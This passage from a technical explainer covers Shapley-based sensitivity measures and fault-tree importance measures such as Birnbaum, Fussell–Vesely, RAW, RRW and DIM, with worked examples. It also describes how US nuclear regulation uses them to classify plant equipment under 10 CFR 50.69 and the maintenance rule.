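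When inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total-order Sobol indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* shows that this can fail when inputs are correlated. In the model Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, for example, the Shapley effect of X₃ is larger than both of its Sobol indices when the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is about 0.7.

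Replacing damage with its logarithm as an input doesn't change the Shapley effects, but changing the scale of the output does. Owen and Prieur's formula for the product of two correlated lognormal inputs gives damage 0.85 and success 0.15 when harm is in dollars. The 0.15 includes the direct effect of success, its interaction with damage and the correlation between them. Hirono and Goda (2026) note in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* that Shapley effects allocate interaction and dependence together instead of separating them.

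Giving every order the same weight is a choice. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". But an analyst may know which input will be learned about first. If a survey of attack success is due next month and good loss data are years away, the second row of the table applies, where success removes 54% and damage the remaining 46%. If there is money to study only one input, the first-order indices show what each study would achieve.

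### Computing Shapley effects

An exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs, and twenty inputs have over a million subsets. Going through every order of the inputs separately takes much more computation. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that cut the computation for k inputs from k! × k to 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million to 1,024 when k is ten.

For larger models, analysts average over a random sample of the orders in which the inputs could be learned. At each step they fix the inputs already learned, draw the others from their distribution given those values, and measure how much the output still varies. Bachoc's *Shapley effects* reports that Song and colleagues advise using as little computation as possible on each step and sampling as many orders as possible. One three-input test in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated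 inputs* used 120,000 random orders and took 730,000 model runs. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) gives a simpler method for independent inputs. It takes N(k + 1) runs, where N is the sample size and k is the number of inputs, slightly fewer than the matrix method for Sobol indices.

If each run is slow, the analyst can use a surrogate. On the same three-input function, a Gaussian process fitted to 200 runs gave satisfactory Shapley effects, but accuracy dropped quickly with 100 and 50 runs. Drawing some inputs conditionally on others is easy for normal distributions but can be hard for other distributions. Hirono and Goda address this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces the draws through a long random walk.

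Analysts can also use data they already have, provided the data contain the real correlations. To estimate how much variance would remain after learning damage and actors, for example, they take each run, find the few other runs with the most similar damage and actors, and calculate the variance of the output among them. The average of these variances is the estimate. Herin and colleagues did this for a model with eight inputs, using 2,000 runs and six neighbours for each run. When many inputs are known, the nearest runs may not be very similar, and the method then overstates the variance that remains. Bennett's *ShapleyX* describes a Python package that estimates Shapley effects from a table of existing results.

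### Credit for an input the model doesn't contain

The main criticism of Shapley effects, which researchers call "Shapley's joke", is that an input can get a share of the variance without appearing in the model's formula. Suppose harm depends only on damage, but someone adds press coverage of attacks to the list of inputs, and its correlation with log damage is 0.8. Learning press coverage removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance of log harm if the analyst learns it first, and nothing if the analyst learns it second. Its Shapley effect is the average of these, 32%, which leaves 68% for damage.

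The problem gets worse with each added proxy. If the list included three almost perfect proxies for damage, Shapley effects would attribute only about a quarter of the variance to damage itself. Anyone could therefore make an input look unimportant by adding near-copies of it.

One reply is that press coverage is informative. If nobody can observe damage directly, a good proxy may be the best thing to study, and Herin and colleagues accept that the behaviour can be valuable for deciding what to study. Analysts can also report the total-order index, which is exactly zero for press coverage and so shows that the input matters only through its correlation with damage. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* recommends Shapley effects for factor fixing, because a value near zero means that an input matters neither directly nor through others. That is right, but a large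 Shapley effect doesn't show that the model depends on the input.

Herin and colleagues propose a different average, the proportional marginal effect, which gives the orders unequal weights. Orders in which the last inputs add little get more weight. In the two-input example, success adds 0.03 when it comes last and damage adds 0.46, so the order that ends with success gets 93% of the weight:

damage: 0.93 × 0.97 + 0.07 × 0.46 = 0.93

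success: 0.93 × 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.54 = 0.07

These are the shares the two inputs would have if they were independent. Press coverage adds nothing when it comes last, so the order that puts it last gets all the weight, and press coverage gets a share of zero. Herin and colleagues prove that any input the model doesn't need gets a share of zero, as long as no input is an exact function of the others.

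They also compared the two measures on a model of a robot arm with four segments, in which the angles were strongly correlated with each other, as were the lengths. The first segment's length ranked highest under both measures, with 35% of the variance by Shapley effects and 48% by proportional marginal effects. Shapley effects ranked the second segment's length next, at 18%, and its angle third, at 10%. Proportional marginal effects reversed that order, with 15% for the angle and 12% for the length. They describe their testing as limited and call for more demanding studies. Work on alternatives continues, and *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) also treats giving credit to inputs absent from the model as undesirable.

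Proportional marginal effects are better than Shapley effects for finding which inputs a model depends on, but they are a poor guide to which inputs to research. They assign only 7% of the variance to the chance of success, although learning its value would remove 54%. Since both measures use the same model runs, an analyst can report both and look for a correlated proxy wherever they differ.

### Dividing a change in the risk level

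The same averaging rule can divide a change in the estimate instead of its variance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) distinguish the two uses in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*. Suppose every input in example one starts at its median, and then attempts per actor rise from 10 to 20 and the chance of success rises from 2% to 6%. Annual harm goes from $20 million to $120 million. If attempts change first, they add $20 million, and the higher chance of success then adds $80 million. If the chance of success changes first, it adds $40 million, and the extra attempts then add $60 million. Averaged over the two orders, attempts account for $40 million of the increase and the chance of success for $60 million.

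Damage accounts for none of the change because it stayed the same, even though it has by far the largest Shapley effect on the variance. A report that uses Shapley values to attribute 60% "of the risk" to an input should therefore state whether it divided a variance or a change. Shares of a change depend on the starting and end points and can be negative, for instance if better defences partly offset a rise in attempts. The section on AI misuse applies this rule to uplift, the increase in harm due to AI.

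### Components as players

Reliability engineers were using game-theoretic values for components decades before Shapley effects, at first without knowing it. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) pointed out the connection in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a report for the NRC. Game theorists had measured a voter's power by how often that voter's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A component has power in the same sense if its failure turns a working system into a failed one.

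In 1975 Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan proposed scoring a component by the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. If the components are equally likely to fail in any order and nobody repairs them, that probability is the component's Shapley value. In example two, harm occurs if A and B both fail or if C fails. C's failure causes the harm in four of the six possible orders, and A's and B's in one each, so the values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

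Another voting measure, the Banzhaf value, gives every combination of the other players the same weight. When every failure probability is one half, it equals Birnbaum importance, which is the top event's probability if a component has failed minus its probability if the component works. In example two, the Banzhaf value is 3/4 for C and 1/4 each for A and B, so the values don't sum to one.

Both sets of scores depend only on the layout of the system. This makes them useful before there are any failure data, but they don't reflect that C almost never fails while A fails 10% of the time. They also require strong assumptions. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip analyse a system in which harm occurs only if component 3 and at least one of two others fail, which gives component 3 a Shapley value of 2/3. Once repairs are possible, the probability that its failure is the decisive one ranges from about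 one half, if components are rarely out of service, to almost 1, if they usually are. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip also warn that assuming independent failures can severely limit a model of a nuclear plant, where one failure often leads to another or several have a common cause.

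## Ranking the parts of a fault tree: four importance measures

Once engineers have failure data, they usually turn to measures that use the failure probabilities as well as the system's layout. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) lists four common ones: Birnbaum importance, Fussell–Vesely importance, risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth (RRW). An analyst can calculate all four from three probabilities of the top event:

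- Q, its probability as things stand
- Q₁, its probability if the component has surely failed
- Q₀, its probability if the component surely works

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Q₁ − Q₀ | How much difference does it make whether this component works? |
| Fussell–Vesely | (Q − Q₀) ÷ Q | What fraction of the risk involves this component's failure? |
| RAW | Q₁ ÷ Q | By what factor would the risk rise if this component failed? |
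| RRW | Q ÷ Q₀ | By what factor would the risk fall if this component never failed? |

The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the first measure in 1969. The second comes from work by the engineers Jerry Fussell and William Vesely in the early 1970s, though some analysts define it slightly differently, as explained below. *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975), a doctoral thesis by an analyst who had worked on the Reactor Safety Study, described both measures and a computer program that ranked basic events and cut sets.

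Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) introduced the two "worths" in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC (NUREG/CR-3385). They wanted to know how important a plant's containment and safety functions were, and concluded that this was two questions. RRW shows which improvements would reduce the risk most, while RAW shows which features matter most for keeping the risk at its present level, and so where to concentrate maintenance and reliability checks.

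### Example two in full

In example two, harm occurs if safeguards A and B both fail or if device C fails. If A has failed, harm occurs whenever B or C fails, which has probability 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 0.05095. If A works, only C can cause harm, so the probability is 0.001. The same reasoning for B and C gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Q₁ (component has failed) | 0.05095 | 0.1009 | 1 |
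| Q₀ (component works) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Birnbaum | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| Fussell–Vesely | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| RAW | 8.5 | 16.8 | 167 |
| RRW | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

C ranks last by Fussell–Vesely importance and RRW but first by Birnbaum importance and RAW. It fails only one time in 1,000, so it accounts for little of the present risk. But it has no backup, so harm is certain when it fails, which gives C the highest RAW that any component of this system could have.

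A and B tie on Fussell–Vesely importance because neither can cause harm without the other. B scores twice as high on the Birnbaum measure, although it is more reliable, because a failure of B leaves only A, which fails 10% of the time, while a failure of A leaves B, which fails only 5% of the time.

An engineer who wants to reduce the risk should work on A or B, whichever is cheaper to improve. Halving A's failure probability lowers the probability of harm from 6 in 1,000 to 3.5 in 1,000, whereas even making C perfectly reliable would lower it only to 5 in 1,000. An engineer who wants to stop the risk from rising should inspect C often, repair it quickly and never take it out of service while the system is running.

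Real plants show the same pattern. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, calculated both worths for risk assessments from an NRC programme that applied the Reactor Safety Study's methods to more plants. The worths varied by orders of magnitude within and between plants, and the systems and human actions most important for reducing risk were not necessarily the most important for controlling it.

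A high RAW can also be a reason to add a backup. Suppose the engineer can afford either to make C ten times more reliable or to install a backup that fails 10% of the time. Both options lower the probability of harm to 5.1 in 1,000. The backup cuts C's RAW from 167 to about 20, but making C more reliable raises it to 196. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, found the same contrast in two small systems and regard the rise in RAW as a sign of over-reliance on one component.

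If the estimates are right, the two designs are equally safe. The backup helps if the estimate for C is wrong or if C deteriorates. If C failed 1% of the time, the probability of harm would be 0.6% with the backup and 1.5% without it.

### How the measures are related

At any moment a component has either failed, with probability q, or not. If failures are independent, the probability of the top event is therefore

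Q = q × Q₁ + (1 − q) × Q₀ = Q₀ + q × Birnbaum

Q₁ and Q₀ don't depend on q, so a graph of Q against q is a straight line, and Birnbaum importance is its slope. Birnbaum originally defined the measure as this slope, the derivative of the top event's probability with respect to the component's.

Birnbaum importance therefore does not depend on how often the component itself fails, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, describe as a possible weakness. But it does help with planning research. They suggest calculating it from rough failure probabilities, then looking for good data on the events that score highest. As with elasticity, it is better to multiply each score by a measure of the input's uncertainty before ranking the events. If that measure is the width of the plausible range, the result is exactly the length of the component's bar in a one-at-a-time test, because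 the graph is a straight line.

The other three measures follow from the same equation. Subtracting Q₀ from both sides gives Q − Q₀ = q × Birnbaum, so

Fussell–Vesely = q × Birnbaum ÷ Q

RRW = Q ÷ Q₀ = 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell–Vesely)

For RAW, the analyst needs Q₁, which is Q₀ + Birnbaum, or Q + (1 − q) × Birnbaum. Dividing by Q gives

RAW = 1 + Birnbaum × (1 − q) ÷ Q

For C, this is 1 + 0.995 × 0.999 ÷ 0.005995, or 167, as in the table.

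Fussell–Vesely importance and RRW always put components in the same order, because one is a rising function of the other. Birnbaum importance and RAW nearly always agree as well, since 1 − q is close to 1 for any reasonably reliable component. Reporting both members of either pair therefore adds little. One measure from each pair is usually enough. Fussell–Vesely importance with RAW is the most common choice, and the two together even determine the failure probability, since combining the formulas gives

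RAW = 1 + Fussell–Vesely × (1 ÷ q − 1)

Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, point out that an analyst can calculate any one of these three quantities from the other two without knowing the system's layout. So if the analyst already has the failure probabilities, adding RAW to a list of Fussell–Vesely scores provides no new information. Mankamo, Poern and Holmberg (1991), in *Uses of risk importance measures*, also note that analysts can often derive one measure from another, but defend reporting several because each has its own practical interpretation. This is a good reason to report redundant measures, as long as nobody treats agreement between them as extra evidence.

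The last formula also limits RAW. Fussell–Vesely importance can't exceed 1, so RAW can't exceed 1 ÷ q. A fails 10% of the time, so its RAW can't exceed 10, and its actual value of 8.5 is close to that limit. An unreliable component can't raise the risk much by failing, because the risk estimate already includes its frequent failures, so a low RAW for such a component is not reassuring.

### Scores that change when the component hasn't

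Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, prefer to describe each component by its Birnbaum importance and its failure probability. In their example, a pipeline has one valve and one pump, and the failure of any one part stops the flow. The failure probabilities are 1 in 100,000 for the pipe, 1 in 10,000 for the valve and 1 in 100 for the pump, so the system fails about 1% of the time. Adding a second valve and a better pump in parallel with the first ones cuts the system's failure probability to about 2 in 100,000.

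| The pipe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Birnbaum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fussell–Vesely | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| RAW | 99 | 47,400 |

The pipe has not changed, but its Fussell–Vesely importance and RAW have both risen more than 400-fold, because both measures divide by the total risk, which is now much smaller. If a company or regulator classifies components by fixed cut-offs on these two measures, improving one part of a plant can move an unchanged part into a higher class.

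The new scores are correct. The pipe now accounts for almost half of the remaining risk, so it is a good place to look for further safety improvements. But engineers tracking a plant's components through years of modifications would do better with Birnbaum importance and failure probability. On a chart of these two quantities, a component moves only if its own reliability or the protection around it has changed.

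Published scores can also differ because sources define the measures differently. NUREG/CR-3385 defined each worth as both a difference and a ratio, so RAW can mean Q₁ − Q. Some papers use the reciprocal of RRW, which makes C's score 0.83 instead of 1.2. European analysts often call RAW the risk increase factor.

### Two definitions of Fussell–Vesely importance

The formula at the start of this section defines Fussell–Vesely importance as the fractional drop in risk if the component never fails. The other definition in use is the share of the risk from minimal cut sets that contain the component:

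P(at least one cut set containing the component occurs) ÷ Q

In example two, the only cut set containing A is A together with B, so this gives 0.005 ÷ 0.005995 = 0.8340. The fractional drop is 0.8332. The first figure is higher because it includes the rare cases in which A, B and C all fail. A working A would not have prevented the harm in those cases, because C had failed too.

For the same reason, the fractional drop is more useful for diagnosis. Haugen and Rausand call it criticality importance and interpret it as the probability that the component caused the failure, given that the system has failed. If the component caused the failure, repairing it gets the system working again. Lambert's thesis includes a method for producing repair checklists from fault trees.

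Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, explain that the two definitions can give different results when the software calculates the probability exactly, and that the gap grows with the failure probabilities. Many programs instead use the rare-event approximation, which adds up the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores any overlap between them. Under this approximation, the two definitions always give the same result.

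Bäckström and colleagues use a system of three components that fails if any two of them fail. If all three have the same failure probability, the scores for each component are:

| Failure probability | Share of cut sets | Fractional drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the system fails half of the time. If one component never failed, the system would fail only when both of the others did, which is 25% of the time. The risk drops by half, as the last column shows, so RRW is 2. Putting the cut-set share of 0.75 into the formula RRW = 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell–Vesely) would give 4, because the formula is exact only when Fussell–Vesely is defined as the fractional drop in risk.

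Bäckström and colleagues make a convincing case for using the fractional drop to set priorities. It measures exactly how much of the risk would disappear if a component never failed, which the cut-set share only approximates. Doubling the component's failure probability also raises the risk by exactly this fraction. The fractional drop works even for models that have no cut sets, such as simulations of a system over time, because the analyst can switch off the component's failures and run the model again. For most fault trees, in which failures are rare, either definition will do. The choice matters when many of the probabilities are high, as they can be in models of earthquakes.

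Exact calculation is fairly easy for a small tree. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) lists routes to failure that can't happen together for a tree with the same layout as example two: A works and C fails, A and B both fail, or A fails, B works and C fails. In example two, the probabilities of these routes add up to 0.005995, as before. Programs that use binary decision diagrams automate this for larger trees.

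The rare-event approximation can also distort RAW. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, describes a common shortcut in which the software sets a failure probability to 1 without working out the tree's logic again. For C, the shortcut gives a probability of harm of 1.005, which is impossible but barely affects the ranking. The error can be much larger for groups. For example, if a component has three ways of failing and the analyst sets the probabilities of two of them to 1, the shortcut gives a probability above 2.

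### Importance of groups: the differential importance measure

Many decisions affect several components at once, as when a new test schedule applies to every pump in a plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) warned the NRC's chairman in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* that a group of components can be significant for risk even when no single component in it is.

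The four measures are awkward to use for groups of events. In example two, the Fussell–Vesely scores of A and B add up to 1.67, but making either or both perfect would remove only 83% of the risk. According to Borgonovo, Fussell–Vesely scores add up for events that are alternatives under the same OR gate, but for events under the same AND gate, the group's score is the same as each member's. RAW requires a new calculation for each group. With A and B both failed, harm is certain, so the group's RAW is 167, which can't be calculated from the individual scores of 8.5 and 16.8 alone. Birnbaum importance has no group version because a partial derivative describes a change in one variable at a time.

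Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure (DIM), mentioned earlier, to deal with this. If dqᵢ is a small change in component i's failure probability, then

DIMᵢ = (Birnbaumᵢ × dqᵢ) ÷ (the sum of Birnbaum × dq over all components)

The shares add up to 1, and a group's DIM is the sum of its members' DIMs. Under the two standard assumptions, that every probability changes by the same amount or by the same percentage, the shares in example two are:

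| | Same amount | Same percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4% | 45.5% |
| B | 8.7% | 45.5% |
| C | 86.9% | 9.1% |
| A and B together | 13.1% | 90.9% |

The first column ranks single components in the same order as Birnbaum importance, and the second in the same order as Fussell–Vesely importance. The two orders can be very different. Borgonovo compared them for 20 basic events, using published importance scores and invented failure probabilities. The correlation between the rankings, with extra weight on the top ranks, was −0.32. The event that ranked first for equal amounts ranked 15th for equal percentages.

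In some nuclear models, the inputs can't all be changed by equal amounts because their units differ. The event that starts an accident, such as a pipe break, has a frequency per year, while pumps and valves have failure probabilities. Borgonovo notes that the Birnbaum scores of the two kinds of input therefore aren't comparable.

For single components, then, DIM with either standard assumption gives no new ranking. It is more useful when the analyst enters the changes being proposed. Suppose a cheaper maintenance schedule would raise A's failure probability from 10% to 11% and C's from 0.1% to 0.12%. The change in A adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the probability of harm, and the change in C adds 0.995 × 0.0002 = 0.0002. The schedule raises the risk by about 12%, and A accounts for 72% of the increase. The analyst can also calculate DIM for a parameter that several components share, such as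 the failure rate of one type of pump. All these calculations can use existing Birnbaum or Fussell–Vesely scores, so the analyst doesn't need to run the model again.

The additivity holds only for small changes. If the failure probabilities of A and B both double, their separate effects add up to an increase of 0.010 in the probability of harm, but the true increase is 0.015, because each failure becomes more dangerous as the other becomes more likely. For changes this large, the analyst should recalculate the whole tree.

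## How US nuclear regulation uses importance measures

US nuclear plants rank their equipment by its effect on two outputs. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year of operation in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. Large early release frequency counts only those that also release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have time to evacuate.

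Both outputs stand in for harm to the public. The NRC's safety goals say that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. Checking this directly requires modelling health effects outside the plant, and most plant studies stop before that stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, explains the substitution in a paper that Markley forwarded to an NRC advisory committee (*Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, 2001). Analysts need both outputs because some equipment affects only one of them. For example, a valve that seals the containment building may do nothing to prevent core damage but still stop a release.

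### Reclassifying equipment under 10 CFR 50.69

The NRC's original rules list accidents that a plant must withstand and classify the equipment needed to withstand them as safety-related. Owners must give this equipment "special treatment", such as testing, documentation and quality assurance beyond normal industrial practice. Regulators drew up the list before they had much operating experience. Later risk assessments showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affected the risk, while some other equipment affected it greatly. The EPRI paper quotes an estimate that 50 to 500 components determine about 90% of a plant's core damage frequency.

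In 2001 the NRC granted the South Texas Project exemptions from some special treatment rules. In 2004 it adopted a general rule, 10 CFR 50.69, which lets any owner reclassify equipment according to risk. The rule is voluntary, but owners who use it must reclassify whole systems, not just the components they want relief for. The standard procedure is the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), also known as NEI 00-04, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NRC accepted this procedure for trial use in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006).

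Analysts start with each component's Fussell–Vesely importance (its share of the risk) and risk achievement worth (RAW, the factor by which its failure would raise the risk). A component is provisionally safety-significant if it exceeds any of three cut-offs:

- Its Fussell–Vesely scores, added up over all its failure modes, exceed 0.005.
- The highest RAW among its individual failure modes exceeds 2.
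- The highest RAW among the common-cause failures that involve it exceeds 20.

The last cut-off is higher because a common-cause failure disables two or more components at once. NEI gives the example of a motor-operated valve, A, that can fail alone or together with valves B and C:

| Failure mode | Fussell–Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| A fails to stay closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
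| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
| A, B and C fail to open (common cause) | 0.004 | 54 |
| A and B fail to open (common cause) | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open (common cause) | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

Valve A is safety-significant because its Fussell–Vesely scores total 0.011, although no single score exceeds 0.005. The common-cause RAW of 54 would also qualify it, and makes B and C safety-significant too. Valve A's individual RAW of 1.7 would not have been enough.

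A component with a failure probability below about 1 in 200 reaches the RAW cut-off of 2 before the Fussell–Vesely cut-off of 0.005, while a less reliable component reaches the Fussell–Vesely cut-off first. This follows from the formula in the previous section for a single failure mode with probability q, RAW = 1 + Fussell–Vesely × (1 ÷ q − 1). RAW exceeds 2 when Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds q ÷ (1 − q), which equals 0.005 when q is about 1 in 200.

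NEI based the cut-offs on values from earlier applications rather than deriving them from an acceptable level of risk. It relies on later steps in the procedure to check that the resulting classification is safe.

### Fire, earthquakes and other hazards

Analysts repeat the ranking separately for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards such as floods and tornadoes, and periods when the reactor is shut down. Estimates for these risks tend to be more pessimistic than estimates for equipment failures during normal operation. If analysts added all the risks together, an inflated fire estimate could make equipment that has nothing to do with fires look unimportant.

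They then calculate a weighted average:

integrated Fussell–Vesely = sum over hazards of (Fussell–Vesely for the hazard × core damage frequency from the hazard) ÷ total core damage frequency

Suppose a pump's failure is involved in 10% of the fire risk and 0.1% of the rest, and fire accounts for 2% of the total risk. The pump's integrated score is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98, or about 0.003. The pump is well above the cut-off for fire alone but below it overall, so an expert panel may decide that its significance is low.

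An owner without a probabilistic model for a hazard can use a simpler screening method but gets less relief from requirements. For example, if the owner has only a seismic margin analysis, which checks whether the plant could shut down safely after a strong earthquake, everything the analysis relies on for the shutdown counts as safety-significant. This gives owners a reason to build better models and prevents them from relaxing requirements based on a weak one.

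### Checking the low-ranked equipment

A component that scores below every cut-off must still pass several checks. Analysts recalculate the scores with all human error probabilities at their 95th percentiles and then at their 5th, and do the same for common-cause failures. They also recalculate the scores assuming that no equipment is out of service for maintenance. For fires, they also assume that nobody puts the fire out by hand.

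These tests look for components whose importance is hidden by a larger source of risk. Suppose a component's failure contributes 4 in 100 million per year to a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. Its Fussell–Vesely importance is 0.004, just below the cut-off. If unrelated human errors account for half of the total and a test reduces their contribution by 80%, the component's importance rises above the cut-off to 0.0067, even though its own contribution is unchanged. NEI cites an EPRI study which concluded that the importance measures and these tests together deal adequately with uncertainty in the model's parameters. But the tests change one group of inputs at a time, so they can miss interactions, for example between human errors and common-cause failures.

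A safety-related component must also pass a check on defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on a single barrier. Analysts assume that the component and any identical low-ranked backups are unavailable, then count what remains. For an event expected more than once in ten years, at least three diverse sets of equipment or two redundant systems must remain. For accidents rarer than once in 1,000 years, one redundant automatic system is enough. In NEI's example, the low-pressure spray pumps of a boiling water reactor pass because other systems can supply water in each accident where the pumps might be needed.

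Finally, analysts test the low-ranked equipment together, for instance by multiplying every item's failure probability by three to five, because small contributions can add up. If 40 components each have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.004 and no two share a minimal cut set, tripling all their failure probabilities raises the risk by 32%. If some share a cut set, the increase is larger.

The increase must stay within the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to risk-informed changes at a plant. Under the guide, an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year is considered very small and is normally acceptable. An increase between 1 and 10 in a million is acceptable if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and the NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. At a plant with a core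 damage frequency of 1 in 100,000, the 32% rise would be about 3 in a million, in the middle band. If the result is too high, analysts can lower the Fussell–Vesely cut-off, for example to 0.0025, and reclassify the equipment.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 limits absolute changes in risk because a ranking can't show whether a change is acceptable. A component with a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.005 contributes ten times as much risk at a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year as at one with 1 in 100,000 per year. EPRI has since proposed absolute limits for classifying pipes and other parts that hold pressure. In *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288*, Ferrante gives one proposed criterion for low significance as a contribution to core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year. NRC reviewers asked how the method accounted for scenarios with severe consequences.

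### The expert panel and the four categories

A panel of at least five plant experts makes the final decision, and a simple majority is enough. Between them, the members must cover operations, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and risk assessment. They look for things the model may have missed, such as an instrument that operators rely on in an emergency.

The panel can move equipment into the safety-significant group but has little power to move it out. It can't overrule a high ranking from the main model of equipment failures, the integrated score or the defence-in-depth check, although it can send back an evaluation it considers faulty. It can move out equipment that ranked high only in a sensitivity test or in the probabilistic model for a single hazard, such as fire. These limits make it hard for a plant's own staff to dismiss an inconvenient high ranking.

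The new classification cuts across the old one and produces four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

| Category | Old class | Significance | What changes for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | High | Special treatment stays, and the owner must also maintain any further functions that the risk analysis relies on |
| RISC-2 | Not safety-related | High | The owner must maintain the functions that make the equipment significant |
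| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Broader, less detailed requirements replace special treatment |
| RISC-4 | Not safety-related | Low | The rule adds no requirements |

Owners save money mainly on RISC-3 equipment. The NRC accepts a lower level of assurance for it but still expects it to work in the accidents it was designed for, and owners can't use the rule to remove it. Equipment mistakenly ranked low therefore gets less testing and paperwork but stays in the plant.

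### Maintenance and plant performance

The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires owners to monitor whether their maintenance is effective. The industry guideline, NUMARC 93-01, treats equipment as risk-significant if its risk reduction worth exceeds 1.005, if its RAW is at least 2, or if it appears in the cut sets that make up about 90% of core damage frequency. A risk reduction worth of 1.005 corresponds to a Fussell–Vesely importance of about 0.005, so these cut-offs are close to those in NEI 00-04. Risk reduction worth is relevant because maintenance can reduce the present risk, and RAW is relevant because maintenance can stop reliable equipment from deteriorating.

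Owners must also assess the risk before starting maintenance work. In 2012, the NRC merged its separate guide for this into its main guide to the maintenance rule. Analysts can recalculate the risk with all the affected equipment out of service. Looking up each item's RAW isn't enough, because a group's RAW needs its own calculation.

The mitigating systems performance index, which the NRC introduced in 2006, tracks the systems that respond to accidents, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps. It uses Birnbaum importance, which converts a change in a component's reliability into a change in core damage frequency:

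index = sum of [Birnbaum importance × (recent probability of being unavailable or failing − baseline probability)]

Suppose a generator has a Birnbaum importance of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the probability that it is unavailable rises from 1% to 1.5%. This adds 5 in 10 million to the index, half the threshold of 1 in a million at which the NRC normally increases its oversight. Fussell–Vesely importance and RAW are less convenient here because both are relative to the plant's total risk.

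### Did the plants get safer?

According to the EPRI paper that Markley forwarded, the average core damage frequency of US plants fell by a factof nearly three between 1992 and 2000, unplanned reactor shutdowns by a factor of more than four, and significant events by a factor of ten. Risk assessments had revealed weaknesses that were cheap to fix, such as safety systems in which a flood could disable both trains, and owners fixed many of them.

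The fall in shutdowns and significant events is stronger evidence than the fall in core damage frequency, because people counted those events, while core damage frequency is a model estimate. EPRI attributes part of the fall in core damage frequency to a better understanding of the risks, so some of it reflects changes in the models rather than the plants. The paper doesn't show that risk assessment caused the improvements. They also came before 10 CFR 50.69, so they are evidence for using risk models to find weaknesses, not for relaxing requirements on low-ranked equipment.

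### The rules in late 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC had 18 months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026), so the deadline was November 2026. The main proposal for reactors, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out in July 2026. It would let owners use numerical risk results to show that a change to a plant is minor enough to make without NRC approval. It would also offer simpler quality assurance rules, scaled to each item's contribution to safety and risk. The NRC expects the package to save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

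The proposal's list of major provisions includes neither 10 CFR 50.69 nor the maintenance rule. NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* listed the 2006 version of Regulatory Guide 1.201 as current in February 2026, although a June 2025 review had identified issues for future consideration. In early October, SEJ's *A ‘Wholesale Revision’ Of US Nuclear Rules Is On The Table* (2026) still described the wider overhaul as a proposal.

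The NRC has already revised its oversight of reactors. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the revisions are the largest since the current system began in 2000, that they cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38%, and that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low safety significance. The changes fit with concentrating on what matters most, but they could also weaken a check on the rankings. Reclassification is safe only if someone notices when low-ranked equipment starts to fail more often. Owners do most of that monitoring, and with fewer inspections the NRC may be slower to discover that an owner is doing it badly.

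### Why numerical cut-offs work here

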